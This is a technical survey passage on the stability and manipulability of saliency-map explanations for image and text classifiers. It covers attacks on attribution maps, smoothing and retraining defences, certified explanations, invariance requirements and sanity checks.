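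The average for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, changed most strikingly between the two main networks, from 0.19 on ResNet-50 to 17.18 on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to its formula, which weights each position by a fraction whose denominator combines second and third derivatives. When all patches influence one another, these terms can nearly cancel, and dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any tiny change. This instability comes from how the method processes derivatives, whereas the plain gradient changes direction only when the model's own slope does. Extreme images inflate the 17.18 average in particular, so its exact size means little.

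Attention rollout, which builds maps by following attention weights from layer to layer, scored 0.09 on ViT-B/16, the steadiest result in the comparison. But its maps were nearly flat, and a map that barely distinguishes between pixels has little structure for a change in the picture to disrupt. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) proved in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that training which makes other maps harder to attack often doesn't do the same for attention-based maps, because softmax forces the attention weights to add up to 1.

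*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes a deliberate attack on CLIP, a newer family of models that match pictures with text. A common heatmap for CLIP scores each patch of a picture by how similar its internal representation is to that of a phrase such as "bench". This is a similarity map, not a strict attribution, because its scores don't divide up the output. The attack, X-Shift, perturbs the picture so that the patches' representations become more similar to that of another phrase, such as "ground", while the picture as a whole still matches "bench".

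In each of the nine combinations of data set and model, the predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.004 on average, but the amount by which the maps changed varied widely. Babadi and Karimipour compared the highest-scoring patches before and after the input was changed, dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. On ImageNet this overlap was between 0.45 and 0.55, so roughly 62 to 71% of the top patches remained in the top set. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, about 84 to 93% did.

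It is also unclear how much of the change the attack steers. The researchers write that the heatmap barely moved when they removed the part of the objective that redirects it. Their figures instead show a larger change without that part, with an overlap of 0.72 for the reduced version and 0.79 for the full attack, where lower means a larger change. They compared X-Shift with attacks on the prediction, but not with random noise of the same size. The experiment shows that CLIP's heatmaps can move while its predictions stay the same, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker can choose where they move.

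### Hardly any tests on language models

Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists 25 works in its table of attacks, and only one of them deals with text. In that work, Sinha and others attacked Integrated Gradients and LIME on DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two text-classification transformers that are tiny by today's standards. The survey calls research on language models relatively sparse. That is still a fair description in late 2026, and there are almost no comparable tests for large models that generate text.

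The image attacks don't transfer directly because text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 3%. An attacker can swap or misspell a word, but a reader may notice. It is also possible to alter the numbers that represent the word inside the network, though not by typing text alone. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes an explanation method for language models, notes that even minor changes of either kind can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. The predictions then become unstable as well, so it is hard to tell whether the explanation or the model has failed.

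Comparing the two explanations is also harder for text. A perturbed photograph keeps its pixels in the same places, so each pixel's score can be compared before and after the change. If someone replaces "film" with "movie" in a review, the score for "film" has no exact counterpart, and a modest change in the other scores may be correct because the model received a different sentence.

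## Can explanations be made stable and remain true to the model?

When a small step in the input moves the gradient map of $\max(a,b)$ from one feature to the other, both maps are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues argued similarly that, in their own attacks, the map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each of the two pictures, and the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. They therefore suggested improving the network by limiting its non-linearity in training or rounding the inputs to a few fixed levels.

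Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, started from what people need. They argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations, because an explanation of one input is of little use if it stops holding a hair's breadth away. To measure stability, they searched near each input for the largest change in the map relative to the change in the input:

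$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|A(x')-A(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

Here $A(x)$ is the map for input $x$. For the max function at $(1.00,\,0.99)$, the gradient flips at a point about 0.007 away, changing by 1.41, so $L$ is about 200. At $(1.00,\,0.999)$ it would be about 2,000, even though the function is the same. The researchers set no threshold for a good value and used $L$ only to compare methods.

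In one example, a tiny perturbation to a photograph of a bull mastiff changed the network's predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient maps before and after looked very different. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than the gradient-based methods. The search tried only 40 nearby inputs for LIME and SHAP, against 200 for the others, but this doesn't explain the result, because a shorter search can only make a method look more stable. Some of LIME's instability may be random variation between runs, which $L$ magnifies when it divides by a small distance.

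Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't, and answered that it depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer debugging a network needs to see its unstable quirks. A scientist using the network to learn about a disease needs to know which features it consistently relies on, and might reasonably want the explanation to be more stable than the network. Ghorbani and colleagues' defence of the gradient is therefore enough for the engineer but not for the scientist.

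### Can a test separate the method from the network?

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to measure a method's weakness separately from the network's. Two pictures that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network, they object, so a test based on such pairs can blame the method for the network's errors. They count $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if the logit of the predicted class $y$ is also close:

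$$|S_y(x)-S_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|x-\tilde x\|\le\rho$$

Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of similar inputs, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathrm E_{\tilde x}\big[\|A(x)-A(\tilde x)\|\big]$$

The similar inputs came from training a separate generative adversarial network for each picture, in which one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The real ones here were about 1,500 copies of the original.

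The researchers tested OSR on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, each with a well-trained and a badly trained network. On the digits, the two networks had accuracies of 99.1% and 69.0%. On all three datasets, OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks. An older measure, which compares a picture's map with those of nearby training pictures, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the badly trained one.

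A consistent ranking across networks doesn't show that OSR has separated the method's effect from the network's, though. A method that always returned a blank map would rank first on every network. OSR also compares raw scores, so a method that produces larger numbers will tend to do worse on any network. Its definition of similar inputs still includes the attacks that started the dispute. Dombrowski and colleagues' manipulated pictures count as similar to the originals because they kept every output nearly constant, and the two inputs to the max function count as similar too. In both cases OSR penalises the gradient for a real change in the model.

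The generated pictures also match the definition only loosely. Kiourti and colleagues' examples use $\delta=5$, and a change of 5 in one logit changes the odds of that class by a factor of about 148 if the other logits stay the same. As printed, the training objective pushes the logit down until it has fallen by $\delta$, and doesn't penalise a larger fall.

In one comparison of saliency methods, SmoothGrad came second for robustness but last for fidelity. The fidelity test replaced random sets of pixels with baseline values and checked whether the fall in the output matched the pixels' total score. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity. They have an advantage on this test, because on a linear model their scores add up to exactly this fall (with a matching baseline), while a gradient gives only rates of change. But SmoothGrad also scored below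 the plain gradient, which has the same disadvantage, so averaging the gradients seems to have reduced its fidelity.

### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a defence that keeps the original ReLU network for predictions but computes the saliency map from a copy in which softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, replaces every ReLU. When they lowered $\beta$ on manipulated images, the original explanation reappeared for all six methods they had attacked. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

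For a single neuron, the two kinds of smoothing are the same operation. The gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^{T}x)$ is $w$ when the neuron is active and zero when it isn't. Its average over noisy inputs is therefore $w$ times the probability that the neuron is active. The slope of softplus equals this probability if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution, close to normal. A smaller $\beta$ corresponds to wider noise.

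Dombrowski and colleagues have no such proof for deeper networks, but they found that the softplus and SmoothGrad maps looked similar. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies. SmoothGrad's noise level also has to be adjusted when someone converts the data and the weights to other units, while softplus needs no adjustment.

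An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. In 100 such attacks per method, the manipulated maps resembled their targets less than they did without smoothing, and the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more so. Smoothing therefore makes manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out.

The max function shows what smoothing costs. The table gives the output and gradient of the original function and of its softplus versions.

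| Function | Output at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ | Gradient at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ | Gradient at $(1.00,\,0.20)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | 1.00 | $(1,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ |
| Softplus, $\beta=100$ | 1.003 | $(0.73,\,0.27)$ | $(1.00,\,0.00)$ |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 1.06 | $(0.52,\,0.48)$ | $(1.00,\,0.00)$ |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | 1.69 | $(0.50,\,0.50)$ | $(0.69,\,0.31)$ |

With $\beta=1$, the map is stable, but $b$ gets half the importance at $(1.00,\,0.99)$, even though lowering $b$ by any amount leaves the real output at 1.00. Even at $(1.00,\,0.20)$, far from the line, $b$ gets almost a third. The smoothed map is the exact gradient of a different function, which outputs 1.69 at the first point. Smoothing with $\beta=1$ amounts to averaging over noise that typically changes the difference between $a$ and $b$ by about 1.8, while the actual difference is 0.01. The map therefore shows which features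 matter across a wide region, which someone may well want to know, rather than how the model arrived at this output.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe the same problem in deep networks. A smoothed map explains a surrogate model, and they call the resulting distortion the explanation gap. They note that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, in which case a speckled map can be accurate and a clean one misleading.

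The surrogate can be a very poor copy of the original network. In their later paper on implicit regularization, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with softplus, using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The maps became almost impossible to manipulate, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. This is probably because softplus is always greater than ReLU, by up to 0.69 when $\beta=1$, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. Dombrowski and colleagues' defence would still take its predictions from the original network, but with a surrogate this bad, the map would explain a network that can't classify images.

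### Retraining the network

If the network becomes smoother, its plain gradient can be both stable and correct. But retraining it to be smoother produces a different network. That suits a developer who hasn't released the model yet, but not an auditor who has to explain a decision the old network already made.

*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes a network so that its output near each picture varies mainly in one direction. The method treats the original network's SmoothGrad map as a direction in the space of pictures. It takes a step from the training picture along this direction, then a random step at right angles to it. The new network is trained to give the same output after the second step as the original network gives after the first. If steps at right angles never change the output, the gradient can only point along the chosen direction.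 The method avoids second derivatives, which would add a lot of computation to training.

Tang and colleagues compared this method with simply training networks with softplus. On Fashion-MNIST, for attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method kept 70% of the top pixels at the top, against 48% for the softplus network. The softplus network did better in only one of 24 comparisons across the two data sets. As they widened the protected range from 0.02 to 0.08, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.0% on Fashion-MNIST but stayed at about 98.8% on MNIST.

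Reducing curvature doesn't necessarily keep a feature ranking stable. In the softplus version of the max function, the top feature changes at $a=b$ for every $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the scores barely change, from $(0.5025,\,0.4975)$ to $(0.4975,\,0.5025)$, when $a$ and $b$ swap values, but the top-1 overlap is still zero.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, work this out for gradients in general. Let $h$ be the gap between the scores of features $i$ and $j$, and let $H_i$ be the vector of rates at which score $i$ changes with each input. After a small perturbation of length $\epsilon$, the gap is at least about

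$$h-\epsilon\,\|H_i-H_j\|$$

Reducing curvature shrinks the second term, but this helps little when $h$ is close to zero. In one of the paper's pictures, a manipulated map that was numerically closer to the original kept only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while a more distant one kept 92%.

Chen and colleagues therefore train networks with two extra terms, one that penalises curvature and one that rewards wide gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest. This takes less computation than adversarial training, which searches for a damaging perturbation of every training example at every step. But rewarding wide gaps also favours networks in which some features clearly matter more than others. This may make predictions less accurate when two features matter about equally to the task, as $a$ and $b$ do near $a=b$.

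The paper on implicit regularization found that a large learning rate can have much of the same effect without extra computation. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step through the space of weights. In a valley of the loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, the steps overshoot by more each time and training leaves the valley. Training with a large learning rate can therefore settle only in gently curved valleys.

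A network in such a valley is insensitive to small changes in its weights, which should also make it less sensitive to changes in its input. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the first layer's values by $W\delta$, where $W$ is that layer's table of weights, and a suitable change to $W$ would have the same effect. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved a version of this link for the strongest curvature. They assumed a constant learning rate, a smooth loss, training close to convergence, and a condition on how the layers' signals grow with the learning rate.

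They also tested it against other defences on Imagenette. To measure sensitivity, they searched for the perturbation that moved the map furthest without changing the output much, scaling the maps before and after the perturbation to length 1. The measure ranges from about 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal. The gradient penalty, their version of explicit curvature regularization, adds the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss.

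| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | Standard |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Standard |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About four times |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | Extra forward and backward pass |
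| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Standard |

The last three methods made explanations more stable without reducing accuracy. The accuracy gain from the large learning rate is slightly suspect, because the undefended ResNet-50 differs only in its learning rate, which may have been too low. Stability improved a lot for ResNet-50 but only a little for the transformer, which was already fairly stable. All the networks were trained from scratch on small data sets, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to large pretrained models.

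The search for a damaging perturbation targeted each finished network, so these figures account for an attacker who knows the defence, though a better attack may exist. The figures don't cover maps made from attention weights, which a larger learning rate can make less stable. Replacing softmax attention with a version whose weights needn't add up to 1 restored the benefit, but existing pretrained weights don't fit such a network.

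Stability can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training made gradient maps sparser and more stable relative to changes in the input, but less stable relative to changes in the output, possibly because adversarial training makes the output change less, so the same change in a map looks larger by comparison. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training reduced the problem, and people rated the resulting explanations as more trustworthy. Such ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, since people can't see what the network computes.

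### Guarantees against every small change

A certified explanation comes with a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change it. Levine and others gave the first such guarantee in 2019, a lower bound on how many of the top $k$ features in a smoothed gradient map stay in the top $k$. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues object in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that a single number for a whole image doesn't show which pixels to trust, so they certify each pixel separately, for any explanation method.

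Their procedure makes 100 noisy copies of a picture, computes a map for each, and marks the pixels in the top $K$ per cent. A pixel counts as important if it is in the top group for more than 75% of the copies, and as unimportant if it is outside that group for more than 75%. Otherwise it gets no label.

The guarantee follows from the shape of the noise. Moving the picture by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and the old and new clouds overlap. If a pixel's label holds for a share $p$ of the old cloud, it holds for at least

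$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

of the new one, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the noise level. With $p=0.75$ and $\sigma=0.15$, this share stays above one half as long as $r$ is below about 0.10. No smaller perturbation can therefore turn an important pixel into an unimportant one, or the reverse.

This radius is tiny. A perturbation of length 0.10, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph with values from 0 to 1, changes each value by about 0.00026, which is less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks changed values by up to 8 steps, which gives a length of up to about 12 for a picture of this size. Certifying against that at the same threshold would require a noise level of about 18, which would leave nothing of the picture. The guarantee also assumes the network is fixed, so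 it offers no protection against someone who retrains the network to produce misleading maps, as Heo and colleagues did.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on 100 ImageNet pictures. In maps computed at the pixel level, RISE and LRP had the most certified pixels, while the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had almost none. In maps computed at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop had very high certification rates, but their maps were nearly the same grid pattern for every picture. In a test with four photographs arranged in a square, these maps localized the photograph of the target class no better than chance.

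Deleting the pixels in the grid pattern still made the network's confidence drop sharply, probably because a grid of holes disrupts any picture. A map can therefore be provably stable and do well on a deletion test while giving no useful information about the prediction.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, test stability by keeping only the parts of the image that the explanation selects, then checking whether the prediction stays the same when a few more parts are restored. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a sea turtle from the selected parts but switched to "coral reef" when three more were restored.

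Earlier guarantees of this kind required a smoothed classifier, which averages the predictions for many randomly masked copies of the input. Jin and colleagues point out that these guarantees don't apply to the original classifier, and that heavy smoothing reduces accuracy. They instead sample random additions and count how many leave the original model's prediction unchanged. About 150 samples are enough to estimate the true share of additions that do so to within 0.1 with 90% confidence.

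But a high share is weak evidence of robustness to a deliberate attack, because an attacker would look for the rare additions that change the prediction. If 459 sampled additions all leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 99% confident only that at most 1% of all possible additions would change it.

Too much stability can also help an attacker. Someone might change a few words of a text so that the model misclassifies it, while keeping the explanation as it was so that nobody notices the changed words. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, observe that earlier guarantees cover only attacks that keep the prediction and change the explanation. They offer one for the reverse case, for models that classify many random subsets of the words and take a majority vote. A word's score is

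$$\frac1d\,\Pr(\text{a subset votes for the predicted class}\mid\text{the subset contains the word}),$$

where $d$ is the number of words. If an attacker changes the result by altering only a few words, those words have to appear in subsets that vote for the new class, which raises their scores. The method is meant to guarantee that the top-ranked words then include altered ones.

The scores add up to the share of subsets that vote for the predicted class. The model has already computed all the votes, so the explanation adds only about 0.03 seconds. In exchange, Wang and Jia drop the requirement that a feature with no effect should score zero. If 80% of the subsets vote for the predicted class, a word that makes no difference still scores about $0.8/d$, so only the ranking of the words is informative.

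## Which invariances should a trustworthy explanation respect?

Implementation invariance, affine scale invariance and the 2017 input invariance all have the same form. Under each one, certain pairs of cases count as the same, and a method must explain both cases alike. A case consists of a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$. With $\sim$ for "counts as the same case as", the general requirement is

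$$(f,x,x')\sim(g,u,u')\quad\Rightarrow\quad A(f,x,x')=A(g,u,u')$$

For implementation invariance, the models $f$ and $g$ have equal outputs on every input, and the input and baseline stay fixed. The model, input and baseline all change together for affine scale invariance.

Kindermans and colleagues (2017) and their critics disagree about whether the baseline should shift with the input. For a shift $m$, let the adjusted network be $f_2(u)=f_1(u-m)$. When a method uses a zero baseline, Kindermans and colleagues treat $(f_1,x,0)$ and $(f_2,x+m,0)$ as the same case, where each triple lists the network, input and baseline. Affine scale invariance shifts the baseline too, so it pairs $(f_2,x+m,0)$ with $(f_1,x,-m)$ instead. Accepting both pairings would make $(f_1,x,0)$ and $(f_1,x,-m)$ the same case for every $m$, so the baseline couldn't affect the explanation.

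That rules out completeness, because in the two-feature network one set of scores would have to add up to both 2.0 and −1.0, the totals before and after the shift of −1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) also derives a contradiction from completeness without a fixed baseline. Keeping completeness therefore requires dropping one of the pairings. The 2017 pairing is easier to give up, because it treats zero as special even though what zero stands for depends only on the encoding.

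### The candidates

| What counts as the same case | Reason to require it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks with the same function | Training can reach one function through different weights | The map can't show how the network computes the function |
| A feature in other units or with another zero point | Celsius or Fahrenheit is the analyst's choice | The user has to convert the baseline, and raw gradients can't rank features |
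| Any reversible recoding of a single feature | Information and predictions stay the same | Integrated Gradients fails; Baseline Shapley passes but relies on unrealistic inputs |
| Two networks with the same probabilities | People usually act on the probabilities | Gradients nearly vanish when the model is confident |
| Two models that agree on all real data | A difference that no real input triggers affects nobody | Someone has to estimate where real data lie, and unused features can get credit |
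| Two nearby inputs with nearly equal outputs | An explanation should hold for more than one point | The map can hide real changes in the model |
| An input and its shifted or reordered copy, if the model ignores the change | Nothing that matters to the model has changed | The guarantee is strict only for exactly symmetric models |

Few people dispute that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation, as long as the explanation is about inputs and outputs. But an engineer who wants to know which internal steps produce a prediction needs an explanation that can differ between the two networks, since they can reach the same answer by different steps.

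A more awkward objection concerns the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods for crediting suppressor variables, which help a model only by cancelling a disturbance, as $x_2$ does in the toy problem that motivated PatternAttribution. For the model in that problem and the input $(5,2)$, PatternAttribution gives the scores $(3,0)$, but it would give $(1.5,\,1.5)$ if the two features varied independently and by equal amounts. A method that avoids crediting suppressors therefore has to treat the data set as a fourth part of the case. Whether a method should avoid crediting them depends on the reader, since a scientist studying a disease would want suppressors to score zero, but an auditor would want a score for every feature the model uses.

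The choice of units is more clearly irrelevant, but requiring "the same explanation" is still slightly too strict. A doctor may want to know how much a patient's predicted risk falls per kilogram of weight lost, and that number should change by exactly the conversion factor when the scale switches to pounds. Scores that divide up an output should stay the same.

The demand for equal scores can extend to every reversible recoding only if each feature is recoded separately. Suppose a model outputs $a+b$, the input is $(3,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley all give $(3,1)$. An analyst now replaces $a$ with the total $s=a+b$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The input becomes $(4,1)$, the model becomes $s$, and the scores become $(4,0)$. The score for $b$ has fallen from 1 to 0, but both scores are right, because raising $b$ raises the total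 in the first encoding, while in the second the total is a separate feature that stays fixed. A recoding that mixes features changes what it means to vary one of them alone, so equal scores should not be required.

When two networks give equal probabilities but different logits, whether their explanations should match depends on who uses the output. A person who sees only "73% soccer ball" can't be affected by a term that all the logits share. But a filter that flags unfamiliar pictures by their low logits would treat the two networks differently, so its operator needs an explanation of the logits.

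Requiring explanations to match whenever two models agree on real data is the most tempting requirement, but also the riskiest. In the bank example from *Fairwashing Explanations*, a rise in the tax rate from 40% to 41% would lower the altered model's output by 5 for someone with an income of 0.5, nearly three times the difference that gender makes. An explanation that ignored behaviour off the data would not have revealed this. The projected map better answers an applicant's question about a decision already made, but when a model is about to go into use, its behaviour on data that haven't occurred yet matters as well.

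*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short proof, verified in the proof-checking language Lean, of a further problem with correlated features. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either. Suppose one model relies more on income and another more on taxes. An accurate ranking would put income first for one model and taxes first for the other, so using the same ranking for both must be wrong about at least one of them, unless it leaves the pair unranked. Averaging the scores over many such models makes the ranking more stable, but the average no longer describes the single model the bank uses.

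Nearby inputs can't all count as the same case. Sameness is transitive, and a chain of tiny steps connects any photograph to any other, so every photograph would have to get the same map. Stability therefore has to be a limit on how fast the map changes, measured for example by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio $L$. Any such limit is a compromise with faithfulness wherever the model itself changes quickly.

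### Symmetries of the model

Some models ignore certain changes to their input by design. A network that reads electrocardiograms may give the same diagnosis wherever in the recording the heartbeat starts, and the output of a model of molecules shouldn't depend on the order in which the atoms are listed. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, argue that a faithful explanation should respect such symmetries. How it should do so depends on the kind of explanation. A list of influential training examples should stay the same when the recording shifts (invariance), while a saliency map should shift with the recording (equivariance), so that the high scores stay on the same part of the heartbeat.

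Let $G$ be the set of symmetries, $\tau x$ the input after symmetry $\tau$, and $s$ the cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same proportions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The two measures are

$$\mathrm{Inv}(x)=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{\tau\in G}s\big(A(\tau x),\,A(x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Equiv}(x)=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{\tau\in G}s\big(A(\tau x),\,\tau A(x)\big)$$

A perfect score is 1. Some sets in their experiments contain more than $10^{32}$ reorderings, so for those they averaged over 50 random ones.

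The plain gradient passes the equivariance test if the symmetry only rearranges the features, as a shift or a mirror image does. Methods with a baseline also need the baseline to look the same after every symmetry. For example, the model $a^2+b^2$ doesn't change when $a$ and $b$ swap places. With the baseline $(0,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(1,0)$ at the input $(1,3)$. At the swapped input $(3,1)$ it gives $(9,-8)$, whereas swapping the first map would give $(0,1)$. The cosine similarity between these two maps is −0.66. Averaging it with the similarity of 1 for the unchanged input gives an equivariance score of only 0.17.

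This is another form of the 2017 dispute. If the baseline is swapped along with the input and becomes $(3,0)$, the map at $(3,1)$ is exactly $(0,1)$. The condition on the baseline is needed only because Crabbé and van der Schaar hold the baseline fixed while the input moves. That is a sensible way to test, since most people use one baseline for every image. A uniform baseline image meets the condition for shifts, but a checkerboard generally doesn't.

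Their experiments covered 12 explanation methods and data including heart recordings, molecules, 3D point clouds, film reviews and images. Two saliency methods failed consistently. Gradient SHAP averages gradients between the input and random baselines, and Feature Permutation replaces a feature's value with values from other examples. In one case, the network assigned exactly the same probability to a T-shirt before and after the image was shifted, but the Gradient SHAP maps clearly differed. Part of this difference is sampling noise. If shifts leave the baseline distribution unchanged, Gradient SHAP would pass the test when averaged over enough baselines.

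Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose a repair, which is to average the explanations of all the transformed inputs:

$$A_{\mathrm{inv}}(x)=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{\tau\in G}A(\tau x)$$

Averaging an explanation over transformed inputs $\tau x$ makes any explanation invariant, and tests on concept-based explanations confirm this. Saliency maps need a different procedure because plain averaging spreads their scores over every position. Each map must be moved back to the original position before averaging, as $\tau^{-1}A(\tau x)$.

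The most worrying result is that gradients can lose a symmetry that a model's predictions nearly keep. This matters because many real networks are only nearly symmetric. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained an image classifier designed with a strong bias towards ignoring rotations and reflections. Its predictions stayed almost invariant during training, but its gradients soon stopped rotating and reflecting with the image. The same happened with shifts in convolutional networks that had learned to ignore them from shifted training examples. Nearly symmetric predictions are therefore weak evidence that the saliency map respects the symmetry. Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a faithful explanation of a nearly invariant model to keep a high score for respecting the symmetry. That is debatable for the gradient, because it reflects a real asymmetry in the network.

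*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) treats the asymmetry as a defect of the network and corrects it through training. The training signal rewards the network for relying on corresponding parts of a picture before and after a geometric change. Like the other retraining defences, this method can't explain a network already in use.

### A map that never changes

A method can pass invariance tests without explaining anything about a model. A blank saliency map passes all of them, and any other fixed map passes those that don't require it to move. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can also pass tests that require movement, because its output moves with the picture. That output stays the same when a constant is added to every pixel, and it is the same for any two networks because the detector doesn't use the network.

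In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested the opposite requirement, that a map must change when the model does. They argue that every explanation method has invariances, and that users should reject a method if one of these conflicts with their task. For example, someone debugging a network can't use a map that stays the same when the network's weights change.

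The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. The second test gives the training pictures random labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

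The gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights became random. On the network trained on random labels, Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a digit, which someone could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, when plotted as absolute values like many published heatmaps, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The outline survives because the input is a factor in both scores, so black pixels encoded as zero stay dark whatever the weights are. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

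The outcome of the test therefore depends on how the input is encoded. After the 2017 shift of −1, a digit's background in the saliency map would change as soon as the weights did. In the NIPS reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a reviewer made a closely related point, objecting that the real problem with these methods is the special role they give to the value zero.

Another reviewer noted that the tests can expose bad explanations but can't identify good ones. The objection to the random labels is that a network may use the same features to memorise a picture as to classify it, in which case a faithful map needn't change much. A single layer of convolution also detects edges, so a map full of edges may describe such a network correctly.

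Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an almost perfect result on these checks. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on how their pixels vary together, and those of two independent patches of noise don't. A method can therefore improve its result by being noisier, which may partly explain why the speckled gradient does so well.

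They also doubt that a faithful map should change completely when layers are randomised. If a network's lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a good map must give the pixel a low score in both cases. When they randomised only the upper layers of VGG-16, the LRP maps still marked a lake and a stretch of grass as irrelevant. In networks with skip connections, which copy activity past a layer, randomising one layer changed the outputs so little that similar maps were correct.

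Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP do poorly on randomisation tests, but they outperformed the gradient when Binder and colleagues tested how predictions respond to blurred patches. Most of these researchers had helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in how it performs, but the argument about lower layers still holds. That argument doesn't account for Guided Backprop's poor performance on randomisation, because its maps looked similar even when every layer, including the lower ones, was random.

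The same kind of control has since proved useful for language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that are each active only occasionally. Researchers often judge these features by how well another model can describe them in words. In many settings, features from transformers with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones. As with saliency maps, a good result means little until researchers have run the same evaluation on an untrained model.

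### What the scores leave out

A saliency map has only one number per feature, so some very different models are bound to have the same map. This is harmless if the answer to the user's question is also the same for those models. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the answer can differ when the maps come from complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

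Two models of a single feature $x$ illustrate the problem, with input 1 and baseline 0. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $3x$ up to $x=0.5$ and $2-x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both models. But raising the feature to 1.1 raises the output of A to 1.1 and lowers the output of B to 0.9, so the score can't be used to predict whether a small increase in the feature will raise or lower the output.

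When a model with several features adds up a separate function of each, a method that is complete and linear in the theorem's sense scores each feature as if it were the model's only feature. The score depends only on the function's value at the input and its value at the baseline (or its average over the reference data, if there is no single baseline), so the function can do anything in between without changing the score.

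Now imagine someone who reads the scores and answers "up" or "down". Since the scores are identical for A and B, the chance of answering "up" must be the same for both, and so in the worst case

$$\Pr(\text{"up"}\mid\text{output rises})+\Pr(\text{"down"}\mid\text{output falls})\le1$$

A coin toss achieves exactly 1 without looking at any scores.

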